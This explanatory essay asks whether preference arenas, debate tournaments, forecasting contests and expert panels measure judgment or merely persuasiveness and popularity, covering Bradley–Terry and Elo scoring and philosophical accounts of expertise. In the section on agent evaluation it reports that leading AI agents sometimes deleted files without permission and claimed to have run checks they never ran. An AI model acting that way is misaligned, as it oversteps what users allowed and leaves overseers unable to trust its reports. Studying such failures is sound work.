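# Can comparative tournaments measure judgment rather than persuasiveness or popularity?

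## How tournaments turn comparisons into rankings

A comparative tournament ranks contestants, who may be people or AI systems, by comparing their answers or scores on shared tasks, with no fixed pass mark. Chess federations have ranked players this way for more than sixty years, and since 2023 AI developers have closely watched a public ranking of chatbots that uses the chess rating scale. Readers of such rankings often want to know which contestant has good judgment, meaning the ability to reach well-founded decisions and beliefs under uncertainty, given the evidence available at the time. Unlike in chess, no rule determines who gave the better answer on whether to change careers or how to regulate speech, so a person, a panel or a later event has to settle the match. What the ranking means depends on which of these is used.

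### Four formats

In a preference arena, the contestants are AI models and the evaluators who compare them are members of the public. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, which a research group called LMSYS started in 2023. It has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". That one vote settles the match, and the visitor need not give a reason. The models' names appear afterwards, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the ranking. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

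Debate tournaments rank people who argue for sides assigned by draw. At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), four teams of two students get a motion fifteen minutes before the debate starts. Two teams speak for it and two against, and judges rank them from first to fourth, for three, two, one or no points. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams win "by being persuasive" within the rules, and judges imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who has no prior view of the topic and does not fall for sophistry. (WUDC has since amended the manual, most recently for the 2026 championships in Sofia.) At the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), two teams of three debate each other. WSDC's *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2024) rank teams by wins and break most ties by the number of individual judges who sided with each team.

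Forecasters compete by assigning probabilities to future events, and the outcomes determine their scores. On the forecasting site Metaculus, each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a forecaster's Peer score on a question as the average difference between their logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that then occurs. Their Peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33, which sum to zero, as Peer scores always do. The sum of a person's Peer scores over all the questions determines their rank. The Metaculus Cup runs three times a year on current events, and in 2026 Metaculus encouraged the builders of AI bots to enter it against people.

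Organisers choose the members of an expert panel for their knowledge. Contestants write something, such as advice on a case or an analysis of a policy, and the panel scores the texts or picks the better of two. Metaculus uses an algorithm that checks accuracy for most contests but gives some to a panel of judges. Chiang and colleagues note that people who build tests for AI models similarly send open-ended answers to experts, paid crowd workers or, increasingly, another language model acting as judge. The panel decides the match by its opinion of the text, and nobody has to follow the advice to see how it turns out.

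### Why people compare instead of grading

Grading needs a scale that everyone uses in the same way. If one marker gives an essay 7 out of 10 and another gives it 5, they may disagree about its quality, or the second marker may just be stricter. Asking both markers which of two essays is better avoids this problem, because a strict marker and a lenient one can still prefer the same essay. Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparison because they found it hard to set one consistent grading standard for so many users.

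Many questions also lack an answer key. In one of the early prompts that Arena published, a user asked how to balance freedom of speech against the harm of misinformation. A multiple-choice test cannot include that question, and Chiang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish a definitive right answer for many complex tasks. LMArena's launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena*, had already criticised the standard test suites of the time as ineffective for open-ended questions.

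Comparison yields only relative results, so someone comes first even if every answer was poor. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* cites the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's principle that entrants in a prize contest should have to meet an absolute standard, not just be the best of the field. Few tournaments require this. An organiser who wants to know whether the winner's advice is good enough to act on needs a further test.

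### Thurstone's ruler

The theory behind paired comparison starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone shown the same two handwriting samples on two different days may prefer a different one each time. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to use that inconsistency for measurement.

Thurstone reasoned that a person's impression of how good a sample is varies from one occasion to the next. He defined his scale so that the impressions of any one sample form a bell curve around a typical value. A person prefers sample A to sample B whenever their impression of A is higher. A's share of wins rises from about half when the two typical values are close to nearly all when A's is much higher, so the share can be used to estimate the distance between them. In Thurstone's simplest case, where impressions of every sample vary equally and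 independently, a sample that wins 76% of the time lies above its rival by one unit, defined as the spread of the impressions. If A wins every time, the method gives the order but not the distance, because estimating the distance requires B to win some of the time.

Thurstone applied the idea to weights, handwriting, children's drawings and opinions on public disputes. He wrote that the "first requirement" is to specify what the judges are comparing. He also extended the method from one observer to a group, provided that the group does not split into camps with prejudices for or against some feature of the samples. This condition matters a good deal when tens of thousands of strangers vote on questions they chose themselves.

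### From votes to scores

Arenas use a close relative of Thurstone's law, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each contestant a single number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, write it in exponential form. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

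P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two competitors of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Nobody observes the strengths a and b directly, so a computer searches for the strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation. When Arena adopted the model, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

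Because each contestant has just one number, the model can multiply odds to predict matches that never took place. In the data of Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its votes against an older GPT-4, and the older GPT-4 won 80% against a much smaller model, Mistral 7B. Multiplying those odds, about 2.1 to 1 and 4 to 1, gives 8.5 to 1, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mistral 7B about 89% of the time. The recorded figure was 90%. One good fit proves little, though, and the model cannot represent a circle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

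The raw strengths are small decimals, so Arena stretches them onto the scale of the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. On that scale, with ratings R in place of strengths,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the arena's early code, which already uses the constant 400. One unit of Bradley–Terry strength equals about 174 Elo points. When a model rated 1,300 faces one rated 1,200, the gap of 100 divided by 400 is 0.25. Ten to the power 0.25 is 1.78, so the higher-rated model's odds of winning are 1.78 to 1, and its predicted win rate is 1.78 divided by 2.78, or about 64%. The prediction is the same for 1,500 against 1,400, since only the gap enters the formula. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

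Leaderboard gaps look smaller when converted to win rates. In November 2026 the top model on Arena, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, which is a win rate of 51% by the plain formula. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena listed at about a hundredth of the top model's price, had 1,436 points. With that 91-point gap, voters would still prefer its answer to the top model's more than one time in three.

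People often call these numbers Elo scores, although they are no longer calculated with Elo's method. Chess ratings change after every game, and change more when the result is surprising, so recent games count more than old ones. This suits players who improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to Bradley–Terry, which counts all votes equally regardless of order, explaining that most AI models do not change after release and that the operator has the full record of votes. The same announcement scored two versions of GPT-4 separately, and the older one received 1,201 while its replacement received 1,152. It suggested that users might really prefer the older version, that the older version had not yet faced the newest rivals, or that the users and their questions had changed in the meantime, which could change a model's score even if the model stayed the same.

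The formula's only input is a list of who beat whom, and nothing in it refers to intelligence, helpfulness or judgment. LMArena's released ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, comes with examples that rank competitors in professional basketball and in the video game Super Smash Bros. In each case, "strength" means a tendency to win the kind of contest that produced the list. If voters had always picked the funnier answer, the same code would produce a ranking of funniness with the same apparent precision. Whoever designs the contest must therefore meet Thurstone's first requirement, to specify what the judges are comparing. A ballot that asks only which answer is better leaves that to each voter.

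### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated or made by another evaluator. Validity is how well it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose a teacher tries to rank essays by quality by counting their words. Two assistants counting separately will get the same totals, both now and next month, so the method is almost perfectly reliable. But word count is a poor measure of quality because it ranks padded essays above concise ones.

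Whether a score is valid depends on what it is claimed to measure. An arena score may be a valid measure of what the arena's voters prefer, and Arena describes its leaderboards as ranking models by how often users prefer them. That doesn't make the score a valid measure of something else, such as which model gives wiser advice.

Much of the work of running tournaments improves reliability. The WUDC manual sets out shared criteria to address the concern that judging without written norms was "inconsistent and random". Even if these criteria led every judge to the same verdict, the championship would still rank teams by persuasiveness, because the criteria direct judges to assess it. Thurstone acknowledged the same limitation in his own method. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, he called its unit of measurement "frankly subjective", but noted that the scale still allows formal checks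 of internal consistency.

Error bars on a leaderboard also measure reliability. The *Arena-Rank* announcement includes a table in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,118 to 1,131. Roughly, the interval shows how far the score might move if a new group of similar voters cast as many votes on similar questions. Arena also uses the intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' margins of error. In that table, Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first, but the second-place model could rank anywhere from second to sixth of the ten listed.

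More votes narrow the interval around a model's estimated lead, but they don't change what the votes measure. Suppose two models have equal judgment, but one writes with more charm, so voters choose it 64% of the time. After 100 votes its estimated lead is 100 points, with an interval from roughly 30 to 175. After 10,000 votes the interval runs from about 93 to 107. This is a much more precise estimate of how much more voters like the charming model, but it is still wrong by 100 points as an estimate of the difference in judgment, which is zero. Exposing that error requires evidence from outside the voting, such as cases where somebody knows by other means which model gave the better advice.

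## Judgment, persuasiveness and popularity told apart

A contestant can win a comparison by giving better advice, by arguing more convincingly or by being more likeable, and the recorded result is the same in each case. These strengths often go together. A good doctor, for example, may also explain treatments well and be liked by patients. But a ranking can be evidence of good judgment only if judgment means something distinct from persuasiveness and popularity.

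### Definitions and cases

Judgment is how well someone forms a view from the evidence available at the time, so a person can have excellent judgment without telling anyone what they think. Persuasiveness is the ability to shift an audience's beliefs or verdict towards a position, whether or not that position is right. It depends on the audience, since a speech that sways a jury may not persuade a room of chemists. Popularity means being preferred by many evaluators, whatever their reasons.

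Plato's *Gorgias* contains the classic case of judgment without persuasiveness or popularity. Callicles urges Socrates to learn the arts of pleasing a crowd. Socrates replies that if Athens put him on trial, he would be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of little boys. The cook would say that the doctor cuts, burns and starves the children and gives them "nasty bitter draughts" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation), while the cook has always stuffed them with nice things. If the doctor truthfully answered that he did all this for their health, the jury would only shout louder. Socrates, whom an Athenian jury sentenced to death in 399 BC, expected no better for himself because he had given the Athenians no pleasures to remember him by.

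The cook is both popular and persuasive, but the two are easy to separate. If the children had voted before anyone spoke, the cook would have won for the sweets alone, without changing a single belief. A chatbot that repeats a user's opinion in better prose can also win a vote without changing a belief, since the user already agreed. Persuasiveness can also occur without popularity. Jurors may find a barrister insufferable and still acquit her client, and she could have argued the prosecution's case just as well. Student debaters at the world championships also argue for a side they don't believe in whenever the draw assigns them one.

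Plato's example is easier than a real comparison because he tells the reader which man is the doctor. Someone comparing two answers to a hard question doesn't have that information. Plato's jury is also unusually bad because it is made up of children. Adults pay for surgery, partly because they have seen other patients recover.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and doesn't trust his own opinions on the subject enough to decide between them. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. A "reputational expert" is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not that belief is true.

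Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and licences), signs of bias, and the two experts' track records. Most tournaments rely on one of these. Debates use the arguments, expert panels use third-party appraisal, and forecasting contests use track records. Arenas use the number of people who agree, though those people need not be experts.

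Experts' arguments give a novice only limited help in deciding whom to believe. Much of what an expert asserts is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning the novice can't check it. The novice usually can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion either, but can see whether the experts answer each other's points. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably, though not conclusively, infer that the first knows more. Speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can make good money from it, as the sophists did in ancient Greece and trial lawyers and their witnesses do today.

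The philosopher Neil Levy is harsher. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He notes that in disputes over climate change, an industry's paid advocates can supply rebuttals that sound as good to a layperson as a scientist's. The two philosophers are partly talking about different opponents. An unanswered point is decent evidence against an unprepared opponent, but poor evidence when both sides have rehearsed.

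Counting heads has a different weakness, which Goldman demonstrates with probability theory. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. The novice should multiply his odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If these probabilities are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4, and even odds become 4 to 1. Agreement from a second expert, Y, who is equally reliable and works independently, multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false, so Y's ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Adding a thousand such disciples wouldn't change the odds. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

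Arena votes can have this defect even though the voters never meet. If people choose the more charming answer whether or not it is better, each vote has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so gives no evidence about which answer is better.

Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Even so, he thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can't assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 today, but anyone there on the day can check it. Someone who is repeatedly right about such predictions must know something that others don't, particularly when the question has thousands of possible answers and a guess is very unlikely to be right.

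Levy agrees that this works for car repairs but points out that it works less well for maintenance. If new brake pads stop the car, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Much advice about life and policy is closer to maintenance than to repair, because the client never sees what would have happened without the advice.

### Practical wisdom

Practical wisdom is judgment about what to do, including which aims, people and limits on one's knowledge matter in a given case. The idea dates from the fourth century BC, when Aristotle, in book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, called it a reasoned and true capacity to act "with regard to human goods". People who have it deliberate well about what makes for a good life in general, not only about health or money.

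Judgment takes more than general knowledge. In Aristotle's example, a man who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light will do less for anyone's health than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle thought that young people could become fine mathematicians but not practically wise, because knowledge of particulars takes years of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* infers that no book of rules, however long, could be a complete guide to wise decisions. This is a problem for anyone writing a marking scheme. Aristotle's own standard was the good person, whose view others should treat as authoritative, so an organiser who adopted it would have to find such a person.

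Aristotle also advised listening to the unproven opinions of experienced people as much as to proofs, because experience has taught them to see correctly. On his account, a wise person may be right without having an argument, and would then probably lose a debate.

Psychologists began to build testable models of wisdom much later. *Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) describes the Berlin model, which treats wisdom as expert knowledge about the conduct and meaning of life, directed at both personal and collective well-being. Its researchers give people problems about topics such as life planning and record them thinking aloud. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and others have focused on how people reason. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026), which proposes behavioural tests for AI systems, summarises this research as emphasising intellectual humility, recognition that circumstances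 change, and the integration of different perspectives, all of which vary a good deal with the situation. The Wise Judgment Consortium, an international project that builds on Grossmann's work, asks people in different cultures which strategies they consider wise and models when those strategies succeed. The modelling is needed because the survey answers alone would show only which strategies have a reputation for wisdom.

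Grossmann is also a lead author of *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), which argues that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is unlike anything in experience. People have rules of thumb for such problems, but these conflict ("look before you leap", "he who hesitates is lost"). Johnson and colleagues therefore regard metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, as central. People use it to find missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and check whether the result makes sense. In the paper's example, a world-class cardiologist realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She considers whether his experience applies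 to this case and then adopts his view.

Accounts of wisdom differ on whether it requires good aims. Aristotle distinguished wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, and held that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Most psychological models also include concern for the common good. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this but treat metacognition as central, and they suggest that serving the common good may often be the most effective course even for a selfish person. The difference matters for any tournament in which users set their own goals. A model that gives a swindler humble, flexible, well-informed help has shown only cleverness by Aristotle's standard, but perhaps some wisdom by a purely metacognitive one.

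They also differ on whether a hard case has a right answer. Aristotle's good person sees the truth in each case, whereas Johnson and colleagues describe a shift from seeking one correct answer to weighing and coordinating competing interpretations. Aristotle also describes a settled state that few people reach, while Johnson and colleagues think most people are wise at some moments and foolish at others. If Johnson and colleagues are right, a single strength score, like the one the Bradley–Terry model assigns, could hide a lot. A contestant might be wise about family quarrels and foolish about money, and a score that averaged the two would not accurately describe its judgment on either subject.

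### Good decisions and lucky ones

Good judgment means deciding well on the evidence available at the time, so a good decision can turn out badly. A patient who dies in an operation with a 95% survival rate may still have been right to have it. Someone who bets their savings on a horse has made a bad decision even if the horse wins. Aristotle made the same distinction for reasoning. He held that a person who arrives at the right action from a false premise has not deliberated well, because good deliberation requires reaching the right end in the right way and at the right time. Under Piran's scoring rule, later outcomes can't make a justified earlier decision inadequate.

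A weaker adviser can beat a stronger one by luck, especially in a single match. Suppose one adviser's recommendations work out 70% of the time and another's 40%, on separate cases of equal difficulty. Only the weaker adviser succeeds in 12% of matches (0.4 × 0.3), and only the stronger succeeds in 42% (0.7 × 0.6), so the weaker adviser wins 22% of the matches that have a winner. Over 25 cases each, the weaker adviser finishes ahead only about 1% of the time. Repetition helps much less if the same luck affects every case, as when someone recommends shares throughout a long boom.

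An evaluator who judges advice before the outcome is known avoids this problem, as well as the human tendency to think worse of a decision that ended badly. But they can judge only the text, which puts them in the position of Goldman's novice.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can turn these difficulties into an argument that comparative tournaments don't measure judgment at all.

1. A tournament ranks contestants by whatever settles its matches.
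2. In open-ended decisions, an evaluator's verdict settles the match, because there is no known result.
3. Verdicts respond to features other than judgment.
4. Contestants train to win, and developers and coaches keep what wins, so those other features come to dominate.

The sceptic concludes that the ranking measures persuasiveness or popularity.

Premise 1 is true, but less damaging than it sounds. A mercury thermometer ranks rooms by the length of a column of mercury, but it still measures temperature because the length rises and falls with the temperature. A verdict could likewise be a usable sign of judgment if the two went together closely enough. Goldman accepts that even the shape of a debate could be such a sign.

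One objection to premise 2 is that results are often only delayed. Advice on repairing a car or predicting an election is open-ended when someone gives it but easy to check later. Fields without visible results may also be linked to fields that have them. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, observes that he can't assess particle physics but can see that nuclear reactors work, and that the engineers who build them rely on particle physicists. Some fields seem to lack both visible results and useful links. Nguyen calls them cognitive islands, where only an expert can recognise an expert, and considers morality and aesthetics likely examples. Premise 2 therefore holds for some questions and not others, and how much it matters depends on the tournament's mix of questions.

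Premise 3 leaves open whether verdicts also respond to judgment. There is good reason to think they do, because recognising good advice may be easier than giving it. Many people who could never plan a kitchen can see that a plan leaves no room to open the oven. Levy concedes in a footnote that adjudicating between answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, since the adjudicator can build on whatever the experts agree about. Aristotle used the name "understanding" for the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters, and distinguished it from practical wisdom because it "only judges", while practical wisdom issues commands. Someone evaluating advice about her own life also knows the particulars. If an adviser recommends a job abroad and forgets that she shares custody of a child, she will notice at once. Seeing two answers side by side helps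 too, because one may mention what the other left out. Hopes for using debate to supervise AI rest on a similar idea.

How well people recognise good advice depends on the evaluator and the subject. Nguyen argues that on a cognitive island people choose advisers who reflect their own abilities. Someone with a moderately reliable moral sense can find a good moral adviser, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick a bad one and become worse. The children in Plato's example were given the doctor's advice and couldn't recognise that it was good. Even an evaluator who can recognise good advice may prefer the more charming answer when the difference in quality is small. The ability to recognise good advice is a reason to expect some judgment in the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the other features have no effect.

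Premise 4 doesn't account for the fact that training to win strengthens everything that wins. If sound advice wins some matches, developers have a reason to improve the advice. A comparison also depends only on differences between contestants. Spelling decides hardly any votes because every leading chatbot can spell, but it would matter a great deal if half of them couldn't. Charm might also stop deciding votes once all contestants have plenty of it. The sceptic can answer that charm may be easier to improve than judgment, and that contestants may always be able to gain more of it, as Brewer's remark about the market for demeanour suggests. Reasoning alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how hard each quality is to improve and how evaluators respond.

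### How much contamination?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises. They show that things other than judgment distort the ranking, but the ranking could still partly reflect judgment.

A simple model makes the gap visible. Let each contestant have a level of judgment and a level of appeal, where appeal stands for everything else that moves verdicts. Both follow bell curves with the same spread. With enough votes for chance to average out, a contestant's place depends on

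score = judgment + k × appeal

where k is the weight of appeal relative to judgment. The result also depends on the correlation between the two, which is positive if contestants with good judgment tend to be appealing and negative if they tend to be off-putting. The table gives the chance that, of two contestants picked at random, the one with better judgment ranks higher. A ranking with no relation to judgment would score 50%.

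| Weight of appeal (k) | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 44% | 60% | 74% |

In the bottom row, appeal counts three times as much as judgment, so it dominates, as predicted in premise 4. Yet the share of pairs ranked correctly in that row ranges from slightly under half to about three quarters, depending on the correlation between appeal and judgment. Plato's courtroom belongs in the bottom left, because the treatment that does the children most good also tastes worst. A contest in which people who understand a problem also tend to explain it clearly belongs further to the right. To defend the conclusion for a particular tournament, the sceptic would have to estimate both k and the correlation, which takes experiments on real evaluators.

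## What votes in preference arenas record

Arena has far more evaluators than any debating championship or expert panel. Arena (2026) reported over 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes as of late June.

### From prompt to leaderboard

Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord who is keeping her deposit, and two unnamed models each draft one. Arena's *How It Works* tells users to decide "which answer best fits your needs". Once she votes, two newly drawn models will answer her next message, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). She can vote as often as she likes, and if neither letter stands out, she can keep chatting until one does. In the early data, LMSYS counted an average of 1.3 exchanges per conversation, so at least 70% of conversations ended after the first exchange.

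The tenant's vote then joins the data for the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS filtered out conversations that named a model or its maker, since the voter might then know whose answer she was reading. It also paired models of similar strength more often, because a match with a predictable winner adds little information. It then weighted the votes so that every pairing counted equally, to undo the effect of this uneven matching on the scores.

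Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a second source of votes, which Arena began to count in May 2026. The site turns 10% of its ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two random models. These visitors are already in the middle of a task, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Arena found that their votes favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had been answering before. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. The advantage of the left position shows that some votes have nothing to do with what the answers contain.

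The tenant loses nothing if she votes for the wrong letter. She keeps both letters whichever she picks, and her vote still counts if the landlord's lawyer refutes her letter a month later.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena says its voters range from students and AI enthusiasts to researchers, developers and everyday users. The first 240,000 votes came from about 90,000 people, fewer than three each on average, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival arena where 88.6% of users have a college degree, more than half have an advanced or professional degree, and the median age is 31. Arena's voters may differ, but neither site draws a random sample of the public.

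Arena's questions also lean toward software. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from spring and summer 2025 by topic and found that about 30% concerned software development and AI. In November 2026, Arena classified a third of its text votes as software and IT services. On Scale AI's platform, coding made up only 12.4% of prompts. A model that programmers prefer therefore has an advantage on Arena that it would not have everywhere.

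Jung and colleagues also found more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting. Voters picked a winner in 79% of these matches, compared with about 72% in the whole dataset. Some of the difference may arise because replies to "hi" are rarely bad enough for voters to choose "both are bad", but the replies were often almost the same, and many of the choices look arbitrary. Purely random votes do limited harm because they help both models equally, which shrinks the gaps without changing the expected order. If 30% of votes were coin flips, a model that would otherwise win 64% of its matches would win 60%, and its 100-point lead would shrink to about 70.

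### What voters can check

The tenant can tell whether a letter sounds firm enough and whether it mentions her move-in photographs, but probably not whether the legal deadline it quotes is real. Arena concedes that votes may not always reflect accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow. In July 2026 it published an audit of more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. Software split each answer into claims and kept those that were objective and checkable on the web. AI search agents then estimated how likely each claim was to be true, and the answer with the higher average estimate won. An answer with no checkable claims drew against one whose claims were mostly true and beat one whose claims were mostly false.

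In the text battles, answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Answers to legal and government questions were the least accurate, but the differences between fields were slight.

Voters may nevertheless favour the more accurate models. In 2024, LMSYS reported that crowd votes were "in good agreement" with those of expert raters, whom it had asked to check the answers' facts with outside sources such as a search engine. The agreement is good evidence that the crowd was not voting at random, and some evidence that accurate answers tended to win. But some of the models were very far apart, as when GPT-4 Turbo won nine matches in ten against Mistral 7B, and agreement is easy when one answer is plainly worse. Crowds and experts may agree less about models that are almost level, as the top two were in November 2026.

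Arena's more recent audit scores accuracy separately from everything else that might make an answer better. Across models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality scores and described the two as "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. If, for illustration, the correlation were 0.2 and both scores followed bell curves, the more popular of two models would be the more accurate one 56% of the time, against 50% for a guess. Most models at the top of the vote ranking lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. Preference scores have risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI has also steadily improved its accuracy.

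Voters may still care about truth but be unable to recognize it, or the models they compare may differ too little in accuracy for it to decide many votes. The audit is also crude, because it takes a plain average in which a wrong date counts as much as a wrong dose. Arena itself calls the checking "very pedantic" in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

The audit's more serious limitation for assessing judgment is that it excludes opinions. Arena's examples treat the US president's age as a checkable claim, but not whether he is doing a good job. The audit would also exclude advice such as "You should take your landlord to court." It can show whether the facts behind the advice are true, but not whether the advice follows from them. The weak correlation is therefore strong evidence that votes are a poor guide to accuracy, but only indirect evidence about how well they track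 judgment.

### Evidence from agents at work

Arena has also begun to rank models without paired votes. In June it opened Agent Arena for AI agents, which carry out whole jobs such as writing software or preparing documents (Arena, 2026). The site randomly assigns a model to each session and estimates how much that model improves the results compared with the average model. At launch, three of its five signals depended on the user, who could approve or reject the work, praise or complain about it, and accept or refuse a correction. The other two recorded how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist. By 13 August, the site had data from 1.8 million sessions (Arena, 2026).

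These users watch a piece of work being made and can try it out, so their approval is probably more informative than a vote on two texts. The signals still need checking. Until the end of September, the score for accepting correction covered only mistakes that users had pointed out, so a careless model had many chances to score and a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena has since changed the rule.

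The two kinds of ranking can differ a good deal. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on real coding work, by 107 points. On the same day it was eighth in the text votes. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in those votes and also led the text votes on software questions, though by only one point. Voters' tastes can't fully explain the difference between the rankings, because talking about code and writing it are different tasks.

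In October, Arena (2026) added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and agents pretending to have finished a job. Newer generations did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. A voter who saw only the final message would have no reason to doubt such a claim, and might well prefer the model that made it.

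### Whose preference wins

Voters differ in what they want from an answer, even apart from accuracy. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday questions that did not call for technical accuracy. Voters chose a winner in 79% of cases. When two annotators reread a sample of 50, they found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that on such questions people mostly choose between two acceptable answers.

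Jia and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, suggest why someone might prefer each answer. As a group, the reasons for preferring the winners were indistinguishable from the reasons for preferring the losers. Some voters wanted detail, for instance, and others brevity. The team also trained a model to rank chatbots for a user with a stated preference. Its ranking for people who like long answers was nearly the reverse of its ranking for people who like short ones (rank correlation −0.83, where −1 is a perfect reversal).

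A leaderboard has to merge such tastes into a single order. Fleisig and colleagues cite Siththaranjan and others, who showed that the Bradley–Terry model does this in the same way as a Borda count. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter's first choice gets three points, the second two and the third one. The totals rank candidates by their average win rate, which is how often voters prefer them to a rival.

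The reason lies in how the computer fits the strengths. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each contestant equals the number it actually had. If every pair meets n times, then for contestant i

n × (sum over all rivals j of P(i beats j)) = total wins of i

A stronger contestant has a higher predicted chance of beating each rival, so the contestant with more wins must get the higher score. The order does not depend on which rivals a contestant beat.

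This can produce a surprising winner. Suppose 100 voters each judge every pair among three advisers. A is blunt, B is tactful and C is a flatterer. Fifty-five voters rank A over B over C, and the other 45 rank B over C over A.

| Adviser | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 | 55% |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 145 | 72.5% |
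| C | 45 | 0 | – | 45 | 22.5% |

Suppose A beats both B and C by 55 votes to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0. The Bradley–Terry model puts B first, about 92 points above A on Arena's scale, and predicts that B will win 63% of their matches, although A won 55% of them. If C drops out, A leads B by 35 points, even though the votes between A and B haven't changed.

Putting B first is reasonable if the question is which single adviser would suit this group. Nobody ranks B last. Choosing B over A gives 55 voters an adviser one place lower on their list, and gives 45 voters one who is two places higher. But if the situation called for bluntness, the majority who preferred A were right, and the ranking still put the tactful B first because of votes in matches against a flatterer whom everyone thought worse than B. The vote totals are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether B won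 by being wise or by being inoffensive.

A model's rank therefore depends on who votes, what they ask and which other models are on the leaderboard. Jung and colleagues found that Arena's rankings change from topic to topic. Developers could also manipulate the rankings by entering extra models, since each model's rank depends partly on the others.

### When preference is the right target

For some requests, pleasing the asker is almost the same as succeeding. Someone who wants a funny birthday poem has the final say on whether it is funny. Creative writing was the largest topic in the votes that Jia and colleagues studied, at 18%. The asker is also the best judge of whether an explanation made sense to them or whether an email sounds like something they would write.

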